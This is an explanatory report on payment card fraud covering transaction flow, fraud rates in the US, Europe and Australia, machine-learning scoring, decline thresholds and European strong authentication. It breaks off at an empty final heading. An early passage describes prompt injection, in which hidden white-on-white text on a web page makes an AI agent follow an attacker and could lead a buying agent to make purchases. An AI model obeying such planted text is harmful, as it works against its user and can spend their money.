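# Card fraud, reversible payments and hijacked AI agents

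## How does a card payment work, and how much is lost to fraud?

Payment card fraud is the use of a credit, debit or prepaid card, or just its number, to take money or goods without the cardholder's permission. The Nilson Report, a trade publication that surveys more than 2,000 banks and other payment businesses, put worldwide losses at $33.41 billion for 2024, down 1.2% from the previous year (*Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion*, 2026). Its publisher, David Robertson, presented this as fairly good news, and in his view criminals no longer outpace the people who fight them.

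Patrick McKenzie argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that banks, merchants and governments have knowingly left this fraud possible. A shop could stop it by trusting nobody, but the checks that turn away thieves also put off honest customers, and past a certain point the lost sales cost more than the thefts. That point depends on the goods. A streaming service with a 90% margin can accept many doubtful orders, while a seller of games consoles cannot. The argument works best when the party that chooses the level of fraud also pays for it, and McKenzie sees room for regulation where firms take risks with other people's money.

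Security engineers are much less relaxed about failures in AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account, code or a payment credential. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a lentil soup recipe, and the web page contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system to finish with a joke about penguins. If the summary ends with a penguin joke, the injection has worked. The joke does no harm, but a planted instruction could also make an agent with a card number buy something. Agents that can make purchases are already on the market. In April 2025 Visa launched a framework that gives agents Visa credentials, and the Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights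 Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026) names autonomous buying agents as a new factor in the outlook for fraud losses.

About one in 930 purchases made with debit cards from large US banks was fraudulent in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, and those banks kept issuing cards. Many of these engineers would worry about an agent that obeyed one planted instruction in a thousand. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all purchases and the second is a share of attacks. Still, the difference in attitude is large, and much of it comes from how card payments work.

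### An $80 purchase, step by step

When a customer buys an $80 lamp from an online shop by card, the payment involves an issuer and an acquirer. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and it approves or declines each payment. The acquirer is the bank or processor that handles card payments for the shop. Visa calls this the "four-party" model, counting the cardholder, merchant, acquirer and issuer. The four parties don't include the network, in this case Visa, which carries messages between the issuer and acquirer and sets the rules they follow. Visa's network connects nearly 14,500 financial institutions and more than 175 million merchant locations, so the shop can accept a card from a bank it has never heard of.

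The payment begins with authorization. When the customer presses "pay", the shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, which passes the request through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open and has $80 available, looks for signs of fraud, and sends an approval or refusal back along the same route, usually within seconds. If it approves, the issuer sets aside $80 of the customer's balance or credit limit, but no money moves yet.

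Clearing comes afterwards, often once the shop has packed the lamp. The acquirer sends the final record of the sale through the network, and the issuer uses it to post the charge to the customer's account. In settlement, money moves between the banks. The issuer pays what it owes, and the acquirer credits the shop. The shop receives a little less than $80, because the issuer keeps an interchange fee and the network and the acquirer charge their own fees. For a debit card from a large US bank, the cap described by the Federal Reserve Board allowed an interchange fee of 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, and one more cent if the bank met certain fraud-prevention standards. With that extra cent, the maximum fee on the lamp is 26 cents.

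Days can pass between approval and final payment. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023), a notice to US acquirers, set new limits on this delay from April 2024. An online purchase that the cardholder starts must clear within ten calendar days of authorization. The limit is five days for most in-person purchases, and thirty for hotels, cruise lines and car-hire firms when they authorize an estimated amount.

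During those days the shop has an approval but not the money, and the approval doesn't guarantee that the buyer is genuine. A shop with doubts can use the time to check. McKenzie describes sellers of easily resold electronics who hold every first order until someone in the fraud department has spoken to the buyer. If the shop cancels during this time, the issuer releases the $80 and nobody has to recover any money. Even after settlement, the customer can dispute the charge and the issuer can pull the money back through the network, which is called a chargeback.

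Some debit networks typically authorize and clear a payment with one message. The Federal Reserve Board calls these single-message networks, and they traditionally handled purchases made with a PIN. Dual-message networks, including Visa and Mastercard, typically send a separate message for each step.

### From dollars to a rate

A loss of $33.41 billion means little until one knows how much spending it came out of. The usual unit for the comparison is the basis point, which is one hundredth of one per cent. The Nilson Report ties its 2024 losses to card volume of $51.92 trillion, so the sum is:

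33.41 billion ÷ 51,920 billion = 0.000643 = 0.0643% = 6.43 basis points

One basis point is one cent per $100, so the world's card systems lost 6.43 cents on every $100, or about 5 cents on a purchase the size of the lamp. The rate in 2023 was 6.58 basis points. For 2030 the publication projects losses of $41.06 billion on $70.73 trillion, or 5.8 basis points. Under that projection, losses rise each year, but more slowly than the total spent.

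Merchants pay far more than this to accept cards. In the United States they paid $172.05 billion in processing fees on $11.24 trillion of purchases in 2023, or about 153 basis points, according to Nilson Report data. The country had 26.31% of the world's card volume in 2024 but 41.87% of the fraud losses, which implies a fraud rate of about 10.2 basis points in the United States and 5.1 in the rest of the world.

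### Headline rates in three places

US debit cards have done worse than that national average. A Federal Reserve Board survey of banks with at least $10 billion in assets found that fraud losses on their debit and prepaid cards rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023. That is the loss to everyone involved; the issuers' share was about 5 basis points. Nearly all the increase came before 2021, when the rate was 17.5. Prepaid cards, at 312.6 basis points, push the average up.

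European rates are much lower. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud reports from payment firms across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives €1.294 billion of fraudulent payments on EEA cards in 2024, a rate of 0.033%, or 3.3 basis points. France had the highest rate, at 5.7 basis points, and Poland the lowest, at 1.3.

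Australia's fraud rate falls in between. *Fraud Statistics Jul 24*, from the country's payments industry body, AusPayNet, reports A$854 million of fraud on A$1.189 trillion of card transactions in the year to June 2025. That is 71.8 cents per A$1,000, or 7.2 basis points.

| What the rate covers | Period | Fraud, in basis points | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cards, worldwide | 2024 | 6.4 | Purchases, cash withdrawals and cash advances |
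| Debit and prepaid cards of large US issuers | 2023 | 17.6 | Purchases only |
| Cards issued in the EEA | 2024 | 3.3 | Card payments, without cash withdrawals |
| Cards issued in Australia | Year to June 2025 | 7.2 | All transactions on those cards |
| All payment types in the EEA | 2024 | 0.2 | Cards, bank transfers, direct debits, cash withdrawals and e-money |

Within each of these places, the fraud rate depends heavily on whether the merchant reads the physical card. In card-not-present payments, which are made online or by phone, the merchant doesn't read it. In Europe, these payments lost 9.1 basis points to fraud in 2024, thirteen times the 0.7 lost on in-person payments. They made up about 28% of card spending but 83% of card fraud by value. In Australia, they made up 87% of card fraud.

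Fraud rates are also higher on cross-border payments. AusPayNet found that online fraud cost 75 cents per A$1,000 when Australians bought from domestic merchants and A$10.75 when they bought from merchants overseas. Overseas online shopping made up 3% of card spending but 52% of the fraud. Evans and McGregor (2026), in *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*, attribute the difference to Australia's industry rules, which bind merchants and acquirers at home but not abroad. In Europe, card fraud rates were 17 times higher on payments to recipients outside the EEA than on domestic payments. The EBA and ECB cite as a reason the European requirement for extra proof of identity, which may not apply outside the EEA.

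The growth of online shopping explains only part of the rise in US debit fraud. Card-not-present purchases grew from 9.6% of US debit transactions in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023. But Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, found that fraud rates on dual-message networks rose for both card-present and card-not-present purchases between 2015 and 2021, even though the United States had moved to chip cards in 2015 to make in-person fraud harder.

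In her comparison for 2023, US debit cards had higher fraud rates than cards in Australia and the EEA. In-person fraud on US debit cards was 14.2 basis points on dual-message networks and 5.1 on single-message ones, compared with 1.0 for cards in Australia and 0.7 in the EEA. The difference online was smaller, though US debit rates still exceeded Australia's 19.2 basis points and the EEA's 10.3. A large part of the US excess therefore comes from in-person payments, where Australia and the EEA have nearly eliminated fraud.

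### Why the published figures differ

Some fraud totals are gross and others net. The Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* (2025) gives gross losses, before anyone recovers money. The difference can be large. Australia's national statistics bureau surveyed people about card fraud in 2024–25 and estimated total losses at A$2.2 billion, as Broker News' *Card fraud surges as one in seven Australians hit by personal fraud* reported. After banks and other institutions reimbursed them, victims were out of pocket by only about A$350 million. That figure is net for cardholders alone, since the other A$1.85 billion became a cost to someone else. The survey's gross figure is also more than twice the A$854 million in AusPayNet's industry statistics for the same year, and a gap that wide is a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

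Timing also explains why summaries of the European report disagree about card fraud. The press release from the EBA (2025) gives card losses of €1.329 billion for 2024, while the report's total for fraudulent card payments is €1.294 billion. Both figures are correct, but the larger one counts losses that payment firms recorded that year, some of which may stem from fraud in earlier periods. Fraudulent card payments rose by 4% in 2024, while recorded losses rose by 29%, so the choice of measure affects the trend even more than the level.

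Definitions of fraud vary too. The Federal Reserve Board told banks to leave out fraudulent withdrawals from cash machines. It also counts only purchases that settled, so the rate excludes fraud attempts that the issuer declines, while a sale that the issuer later charges back stays in the spending total. European firms do not have to check whether a refunded direct debit was fraudulent, so the thirteen countries that reported no direct debit fraud in 2024 may still have had some.

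The fraud rate also depends on whether one counts payments or money. In the EEA, 17 million of 111 billion card payments were fraudulent in 2024, or 0.015%. This is less than half the rate by value, because the average fraudulent card payment was €76, compared with €36 for all card payments.

The choice of denominator can distort a comparison of fraud rates more than anything else. The European report's headline rate of about 0.002% of the value of payments, or 0.2 basis points, is far below Nilson's 6.4 largely because it covers every type of payment, including bank transfers, which average €5,370 each and include large payments between companies. Cards account for only about 2% of that value but 31% of the fraud. The better measure of a European's risk on a card is the card fraud rate of 0.033%, which is more than ten times as high.

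## How do machines decide which payments to approve?

When the request for the $80 lamp reaches the issuer, software estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The issuer's rules turn that estimate into an approval, a refusal or a request for more proof, without a person reviewing the payment. The card network and the shop's payment processor often run their own models on the same payment. Yeh, Saini and colleagues report in *TREASURE* (2025) that Visa uses more than 100 machine-learning models, one of which makes the decision for the issuer when the issuer's systems are unavailable.

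### Scoring a payment

An authorization request contains fairly little information: the time, card number, issuing bank, card type, merchant, amount and some other fields. An $80 lamp may be a routine purchase for one cardholder and very unusual for another, so the scoring system has to look up the card's past transactions.

It turns that history into features, which are numbers a model can use. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) explains that a data scientist might add a feature that measures a sudden spike in purchases. Other features compare a merchant with its peers. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Visa system that sorts merchants into 56 groups by behaviour. The system can then pick out a merchant with far more activity across different locations than is normal for its group.

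The model combines the features into a score, and a higher score means a more suspicious payment. The customer is waiting during all this, and Ant International, which processes card payments for online merchants, allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*). Fetching the history of the user, card and device takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model takes about 47 more on average. A separate program then applies the company's rules to the score and returns a decision.

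Rules decide some payments regardless of the fraud score. For example, an issuer will refuse a card reported stolen, however ordinary the purchase looks. It approves other payments if their scores are low and refuses those with the highest scores. For scores in between, it can ask the buyer to prove who they are, which stops some thieves but also loses some sales when honest buyers give up.

### From neural networks to transaction models

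In the early 1990s, banks were already using neural networks, which learn patterns from past examples, to fight card fraud. At Mellon Bank, investigators using a system from the software company Nestor found four cases of fraud a day, 28 times the earlier rate, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. The time flagged accounts stayed blocked before an investigator took them on fell from 11 days to two. Colonial National Bank credited Falcon, a rival system from HNC, with cutting its losses from counterfeit and undelivered cards by as much as half. These are before-and-after figures from satisfied customers, so other changes at the banks may explain part of the gain.

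Boosted decision trees later became a standard tool. A decision tree sorts payments with a series of questions, such as whether the amount is over $200 and whether the card has been used at this merchant before. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, began with simpler statistical models, then combined boosted trees with a neural network. It dropped the trees in mid-2022, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

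The newest systems use the same training method as chatbots. A chatbot's model learns by predicting the next word, and a transaction model can learn by predicting a cardholder's next purchase. Yeh and colleagues trained such a model on about six billion Visa transactions from 30 million cardholders. It predicted the next merchant correctly 14% of the time, which is impressive on a network with more than 150 million merchant locations. In offline tests, it was 111% better than Visa's deployed system at detecting abnormal behaviour. A version trained only to detect abnormal behaviour was already 96% better, so most of the gain did not depend on learning to predict purchases. Visa keeps the underlying measure secret, so outsiders cannot convert either percentage into a number of frauds caught.

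Other companies report gains that are as large and as hard to compare. In card testing, criminals run small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe's new model raised detection of these attacks on its largest users from 59% to 97%, according to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*. Stripe advertises this as a 64% improvement, which is the relative increase. JPMorgan replaced separate models for fraud, authorization and payment retries with a single one and reported up to 85.5% better detection of card fraud, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026). *PRAGMA* (2026) reports that the digital bank Revolut uses one model for fraud, credit scoring and product recommendations.

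Ant's results are more informative because the company ran a randomised trial on live payments. From June to October 2026, it randomly assigned payments to boosted trees, an older neural network or its new transaction model. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments. Han and colleagues then counted how many of the payments that turned out badly were among the 0.5% each model had scored as most suspicious. For the next ten weeks, the company used each model's scores to make real decisions and compared the resulting chargebacks.

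| Model | Bad payments found in the top 0.5% of scores | Chargeback rate, compared with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 7.4% | – |
| Older neural network | 16.5% | 12.5% lower |
| Transaction model | 29.8% | 26.1% lower |

The paper's main figure is a 37.88% fall in the loss rate over the full four months, but the 26.1% figure is more reliable because it covers only the weeks when the models made decisions and adjusts for differences in dates. Chargebacks fell by only about a quarter, even though four times as many bad payments were found as with the boosted trees. Even the best model missed 70% of the bad payments at that setting.

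### Why most alerts are false

Ant could have caught more fraud by stopping more payments, but nearly all of the extra payments stopped would have been genuine. Fraud is so rare that even a good detector's alarms are mostly false. Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp, in *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, put the rate at about one transaction in a thousand. At that rate, a program that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no fraud.

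Suppose that 100,000 payments include 100 frauds. A model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good payments:

Frauds flagged: 80% of 100 = 80

Good payments flagged: 0.5% of 99,900 ≈ 500

Share of alerts that are fraud: 80 ÷ 580 ≈ 14%

About six in seven alerts are false, although the model correctly clears 99.5% of genuine payments. It also misses 20 frauds. Even if it caught every fraud, the share of alerts that are real fraud would rise only to 17%. Cutting the proportion of genuine payments it wrongly flags from 0.5% to 0.1% would raise that share to 44%.

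The 80% figure in this example is generous. If Ant's transaction model scored the same 100,000 payments and could stop 500 of them, it would catch about 30 frauds at its measured rate, or 6% of the payments it stopped. The boosted trees would catch about seven.

A false decline is a genuine payment that an issuer or processor refuses because it looks like fraud. Expensive, infrequent purchases cause many of them. Flinter's example is a wedding ring, which costs far more than the buyer's usual purchases and comes from a shop the buyer has probably never used. He reports that Mastercard's new transaction model is better at recognising such purchases as legitimate, but gives no numbers.

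Public figures on false declines are scarce, and most come from companies that sell ways to reduce them. Stripe's fraud system wrongly blocks about 0.1% of legitimate payments, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*. At a fraud rate of one payment in a thousand, that means roughly one legitimate payment is blocked for every fraud attempted. According to WhiteSight, Stripe has recovered more than $6 billion in wrongly declined payments. That figure excludes customers who gave up or paid another way, so it doesn't measure the total value of false declines.

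Issuers seem to take the problem seriously. *Nearly 9 in 10 Card Issuers Turn to AI to Stop Fraud* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which 89% of issuers planned to adopt or expand AI to stop fraud without blocking good sales. More information can reduce both fraud and false alarms. Stripe says its customised models caught at least 15% more fraud, without raising more false alarms, when merchants shared data such as a customer's loyalty status. Without new information, however, a stricter setting that stops more thieves also turns away more customers.

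### Where to set the cut-off

How strict the setting should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss from approving a fraud, and *m* the cost of refusing a good customer, which is mainly the profit on the lost sale.

Approving the payment costs *L* if it is fraudulent, so the expected cost is *pL*. Refusing it costs *m* if the customer is genuine, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*m*. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

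*pL* > (1 − *p*)*m*

which rearranges to

*p* > *m* ÷ (*m* + *L*)

If refusing a good customer costs $5 and approving a fraud costs $100, refusing a payment is cheaper only when its chance of being fraudulent is above 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8%. Take 100 payments that each have a 4% chance of being fraudulent. Approving them all lets through about four frauds, which cost $400. Refusing them all turns away about 96 good customers, which costs $480. Approving them all is therefore cheaper, even though some are almost certainly fraudulent.

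At the same prices, refusing all 580 flagged payments would cost $2,500 in lost sales and prevent $8,000 of fraud, so it would be worthwhile overall. But the 14% chance of fraud is an average across all the alerts. Some flagged payments may have only a 2% chance of being fraudulent, and the issuer would do better to approve those.

For a merchant, the cut-off equals the profit margin. A shop that falls victim to card fraud usually loses the goods and doesn't keep the payment, so *L* is what the goods cost it. The profit on a genuine sale, *m*, is the price minus that cost, so *m* and *L* add up to the price. This accounts for McKenzie's contrast between games consoles and streaming. A console seller with a 5% margin should refuse any order with more than a 5% chance of fraud, while a streaming service with a 90% margin could accept orders that are far more likely than not to be fraudulent.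 In practice, dispute fees add to *L* and make the streaming service's cut-off much lower.

The calculation needs a probability of fraud, and a raw score may not be one. A score of 0.9 may mean only that a payment looks more suspicious than one with a score of 0.8. To turn scores into probabilities, the operator has to check what share of past payments with a given score proved fraudulent. A fixed quota like Ant's avoids this step because it needs only a ranking from most to least suspicious. But a quota alone would stop the same share of payments on a day with little fraud as during an attack.

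### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Checking scores against outcomes is hard because the outcomes are slow to appear. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) used data from a working detection system to measure the delay between the first fraud on a card and the moment the card was blocked. The delay was under an hour for only 1% of the cards, under a day for 30%, and up to a week or ten days for most of the rest. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, so a faster system would have had more evidence to use and losses to prevent.

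Detection systems get many of their confirmed fraud cases from chargebacks, which can take weeks to arrive. Human reviewers take minutes to hours, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), but they check only a small selection of payments. One solution is to train two models and average their scores. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a design in which one model learns from alerts that investigators have just checked, and the other learns from older payments, whose outcomes have had time to emerge.

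The delay in disputes also affects the evidence for new models. Ant's trial ended on October 14, 2026, and the company counted only disputes received by October 25. Many disputes over the October purchases must have arrived later. Because Ant assigned payments to the three models at random, the missing disputes should affect them about equally, so the comparison between them probably holds, but the measured loss rates would be too low.

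Criminals also change their methods faster than companies can replace fraud detection models. Fang and colleagues write that Visa typically needs at least several months to integrate, validate and release a new version of a model. They instead leave the main model unchanged and give it a new summary of card and merchant behaviour every week. In live use, this improved Visa's main business measure by 9% to 14% across four models, though the company does not disclose what that measure is.

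Refused payments pose a different problem, because the processor never learns whether they were fraudulent. Suppose a processor refuses every order over $500 from a new device. None of those orders can lead to a chargeback or prove genuine, so the next model has no examples from which to learn whether the refusals were right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary delay. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decisions and to whether the payment was fraudulent, the measured performance is merely out of date. But if the model's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, the measurement is biased, and waiting longer won't fix it.

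The solution is to approve some suspicious payments on purpose. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how Stripe adds randomness to its live decisions to evaluate its models properly and collect unbiased data for new ones. If a processor lets through a random one in twenty of the payments it would otherwise block, each of these can count as twenty in the statistics. For the 580 alerts, this means approving 29 payments, of which about four would be fraudulent. At the prices used above, those four cost $400 and the 25 good sales bring in $125, so the information costs $275. For a similar purpose, Ant's models scored payments for the first eight weeks without stopping any, so the company could see what happened to those that each model would have blocked.

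### The case for tolerating some fraud

A processor that approves suspicious payments to learn from them accepts fraud losses in exchange for information. McKenzie thinks every sensible merchant also accepts fraud losses, mostly in exchange for sales. In his example, a newly hired director of fraud has to propose a target for fraud losses to the chief executive, and proposing zero would be as foolish as a marketing director planning to spend nothing on marketing.

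McKenzie considers what the last dollar spent on fraud prevention achieves, since each added check tends to stop less fraud and annoy more people. Asking for a billing address helps catch thieves, but longer checkout forms lose buyers. Requiring customers to open an account gives the shop a history to judge them by, but drives away people who would rather check out as guests. His extreme example is a shop that requires a handshake before each sale, which would keep out criminal gangs abroad but also nearly all of its customers.

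"The best amount of *prevention*" is more exact than "the best amount of fraud", because nobody gains from the fraud itself and a free method of stopping all of it would be welcome. McKenzie gives no figures for how many sales are lost to each check, so his essay explains why merchants do best by tolerating some fraud, but doesn't show that any real merchant tolerates close to the right amount. The cut-off formula supports his main point because the cut-off is above zero as long as refusing a good customer costs something and a fraud costs a limited amount. It therefore makes sense to approve some payments that might be fraudulent.

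The cut-off also falls as the possible loss, *L*, rises. A card's credit limit or balance limits *L*. With *m* still at $5, a possible loss of $10,000 lowers the cut-off to 0.05%, and a possible loss of $1 million lowers it to 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. No issuer could tell from experience whether its model was accurate at that level, because it would need the outcomes of millions of similar payments to see even a few frauds. Card companies can estimate the cost of ordinary fraud because they have seen so much of it, and because the losses mostly come one at a time, so last year's average is a fair guide to this year's losses.

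The calculation can also go wrong when the party making the decision doesn't pay the full cost of its mistakes. Suppose a company earns $5 on each good sale but bears only a tenth of any fraud loss. For the company, *L* is then $10 instead of $100, so its cut-off rises from 4.8% to 33%. It will approve a payment with a one-in-four chance of being fraudulent, because its expected profit of $3.75 is more than the $2.50 it expects to lose to fraud. The total expected fraud loss on that payment is $25, and other people bear the remaining $22.50.

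An issuer can also refuse too many payments. If it stood to lose the full $80 on the lamp and counted only its 26-cent fee as the gain, it would refuse any payment with more than a 0.3% chance of fraud. The shop would lose many sales that were worth the risk. A real issuer has more at stake than the fee, since a customer whose card keeps being declined will start to use another one.

McKenzie extends his argument to benefits fraud and tax evasion, and holds that society should accept some of each, though there is no profit margin to determine how much. An honest claimant who is wrongly refused goes without money they are owed, which could justify more tolerance than any shop would show. But somebody has to make that judgement openly, and McKenzie concedes that few politicians would want to. He is more cautious about identity theft, which he uses as an example of firms taking risks with other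 people's money. A lender gains customers by opening accounts with few checks, but when a thief opens one in a stranger's name, part of the cost falls on the stranger, who never did business with the lender.

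## When is the payer asked for extra proof?

An issuer that doubts a payment can require the buyer to prove who they are instead of approving or refusing it outright. For online card payments, this usually happens before the authorization request, through a messaging protocol called 3-D Secure that the major card networks use.

### The 3-D Secure messages

When the customer buying the lamp presses "pay", the shop's software gathers the card number, the price, the shop's identity, the delivery address and details of the customer's phone or browser. It sends them to the card network's directory server, which identifies the bank that issued the card and forwards the data to that bank's access-control server to score the risk. If the customer is using a familiar phone and sending the lamp to their home address, the score will probably be low. The access-control server then sends back a confirmation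 without the customer noticing.

If the score is too high, the access-control server requests a challenge. The shop's page opens a window connected to the bank, or the bank's app shows a prompt. The customer answers the bank directly, so the shop never sees the password or fingerprint. The server reports the result, and the shop attaches proof of it to the authorization request. The bank can still decline the payment, for example because the account is empty.

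3-D Secure gives the issuer device and delivery details that an authorization request doesn't contain, which can help even when the issuer doesn't ask the payer for extra proof. Shops benefit from using it because if a payment passes the check and later turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer usually bears the loss instead of the shop.

### Two factors and a linked payment

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments that the payer initiates, unless an exemption applies. 3-D Secure is the usual way to do this check online, but if the issuer approves a payment through 3-D Secure without asking the customer for proof, that doesn't count as strong authentication.

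The payer has to supply two factors of different kinds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which contains the detailed technical standards, lists three kinds: something only the user knows, something only the user possesses, and something the user is. A common pair is a registered phone and a fingerprint. The factors must be independent, so that a thief who breaks one doesn't also get the other. This is hard to ensure when the customer shops and authenticates on the same phone, and the regulation requires safeguards for that case. The procedure also assumes that a person is there to respond, which is awkward if an AI agent is doing the shopping.

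For online payments, the proof must also be tied to the amount and the payee. If a customer approves €80 to a lamp shop, a criminal who intercepts the resulting code can't use it to send €800 to someone else. When the final price isn't known in advance, the customer approves a maximum.

Several kinds of payment are exempt from strong authentication, including small contactless purchases, repeat payments to the same payee, and payments at unattended terminals such as toll gates, where stopping to authenticate could cause queues and accidents. According to the EBA and ECB, strong authentication covered about 64% of electronic card payments by value in 2024 but only 40% by number, mainly because contactless payment has become standard in shops.

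### The risk-analysis exemption

The exemption card firms use most online is for payments they judge to be low-risk. It accounted for 29% of online card payments that went through without strong authentication in 2024. *Article 18 Transaction risk analysis*, part of the same regulation, sets conditions for both the payment and the provider, which can be the issuer or the acquirer.

The provider must score each payment in real time, taking into account the payer's past spending and the locations of the payer and payee. It can't use the exemption if it finds any of six warning signs:

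- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
- unusual information about the payer's device or software
- malware during the authentication session
- a known fraud scenario
- an abnormal location for the payer
- a high-risk location for the payee

A payment with none of these signs still qualifies only if the provider's own fraud rate is low enough for the amount being paid. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) sets the limits for online card payments at 13, 6 and 1 basis points.

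| Largest payment that can skip the challenge | Highest permitted fraud rate, in basis points | Fraud permitted on €1 billion of online card payments |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 13 | €1.3 million |
| €250 | 6 | €600,000 |
| €500 | 1 | €100,000 |

This exemption is never available above €500. The permitted fraud rate falls as the amount rises, much as an issuer's cut-off falls when it has more to lose. If payments at each maximum had the permitted fraud rate, the expected loss would be about the same on €100 (13 cents) and €250 (15 cents), but much lower on €500 (5 cents).

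The next article, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 19 Calculation of fraud rates*, defines the rate. The provider divides the value of its fraudulent online payments of that type over 90 days by the value of all its online payments of that type, whether the payer authenticated or an exemption applied. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA objected that such a broad measure would keep many providers from qualifying for the higher limits, and the EBA replied by referring to the wording of the article.

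That objection is partly right, because the 2024 average fraud rate of 9.1 basis points on European online card payments would qualify a provider for the €100 limit but not for €250. The comparison is rough, since the published average covers some payments that the legal formula leaves out. But the EBA has confirmed that to use the exemption, a provider needs only its own fraud rate to be low enough, not those of the other firms involved in the payment.

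A provider whose fraud rate goes over a limit must tell its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. Under *Article 20 Cessation of exemptions based on transaction risk analysis*, it loses the exemption for that range of amounts after two consecutive quarters above the limit. It can use the exemption again once its rate has been at or below the limit for one quarter and it has given the regulator evidence of this. For example, a provider whose fraud rate rises from 5 basis points to 8 and stays there for two quarters must stop using the exemption for payments between €100 and €250, but can keep using it for smaller ones.

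The regulation thus tolerates a set level of fraud. A provider with 13 cents of fraud per €100 can still skip the challenge on small purchases. If it has more fraud than that, the penalty is having to challenge more customers, some of whom may leave for competitors.

The fraud rate defined in law counts all fraud, whoever pays for it, which partly addresses the problem of firms taking risks with other people's money. But the rate is an average, so a provider with many very safe payments can meet the limit while some groups of customers suffer much more fraud.

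The EBA and ECB found that providers rarely use the exemption for bank transfers. Most should qualify easily, because the permitted fraud rates for transfers are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 basis points at the same three amounts and the average is only about 0.1. The EBA and ECB suggest that providers may be putting security ahead of convenience. A provider that skips the check also becomes liable if the payment proves to be unauthorised, and the average transfer is far larger than the average card payment.

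### How much fraud does authentication prevent?

Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. For payments to recipients outside the EEA, the fraud rate without strong authentication was three times the rate with it by value, and four times by number of payments.

The threefold difference linked to authentication can explain only part of the 17-fold gap in fraud rates between card payments leaving the EEA and domestic ones. Even authenticated payments to recipients outside the EEA must therefore have had several times the domestic fraud rate. The merchants are different, and the EBA and ECB also mention weak cooperation between payment firms in different countries.

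The twofold difference inside the EEA isn't a clean measure either, because providers choose which payments to challenge. Suppose an issuer sorts 100,000 online payments into 80,000 that look safe and 20,000 that look risky. Thieves are behind 40 of the safe-looking payments and 200 of the risky ones. The issuer challenges only the risky group, and the challenge stops 90% of the fraud there:

Fraud rate without a challenge: 40 ÷ 80,000 = 0.05%

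Fraud rate with a challenge: 20 ÷ 20,000 = 0.1%

The challenged payments have twice the fraud rate of the others, although the challenge prevented 180 of the 240 frauds. Authenticated European bank transfers similarly have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to providers' tendency to authenticate larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems.

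For cards, the same selection would make authentication look less effective than it is. Other differences between the groups make it look more effective. The authenticated group includes chip-and-PIN purchases in shops, which have little fraud partly for reasons other than the second factor. The other group includes charges that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, which had fraud rates of 12 to 15 basis points in 2024. Thieves also look for payments that won't trigger a challenge. If every payment required one, some of those thieves would give up and others would find a way round it, so fraud wouldn't simply fall to the rate now seen on authenticated payments.

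A better test would resemble Ant's trial of fraud models. The issuer would challenge a random half of similar payments and compare losses between the two halves. Without such a test, the European figures suggest that authentication reduces card fraud, but they don't show by how much.

Card payments that skipped the challenge under the risk-analysis exemption had a fraud rate of about 8 to 9 basis points in 2024, close to the 9.1 basis points for online card payments generally. Risk scoring therefore seems to pick out payments that are about as safe without a challenge as the average online payment is under the current mix of checks. But these payments were supposed to be low-risk, so an average fraud rate is not a strong result.

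### Victims who complete the challenge

A challenge shows that the cardholder approved a payment, but a criminal may have persuaded them to do it. For example, a thief who already has the card number might phone the victim, pretending to be from the bank's fraud department. The thief starts a purchase, the bank sends its prompt, and the thief says that pressing "approve" will cancel a suspicious charge. Both authentication factors are genuine, and the prompt may even show the correct amount and shop, but the thief has given the victim a reason to ignore those details.

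Manipulation of the cardholder is still a small part of card fraud. In 2024 it accounted for 9% of online card fraud by value, compared with 56% for theft of card details. It made up only 2% by number, so these payments were unusually large on average. Across all card payments, online and in person, its share of fraud by value rose from 6% in 2022 to between 8% and 9% in 2024. In bank transfers, deception of the payer causes most of the fraud.

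The EBA concludes that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that manipulation of payers needs new defences. The rising share of fraud that involves manipulation may be partly a result of strong authentication's success, because criminals who can't pass the check themselves have to trick the payer into doing it.

### Honest buyers who give up

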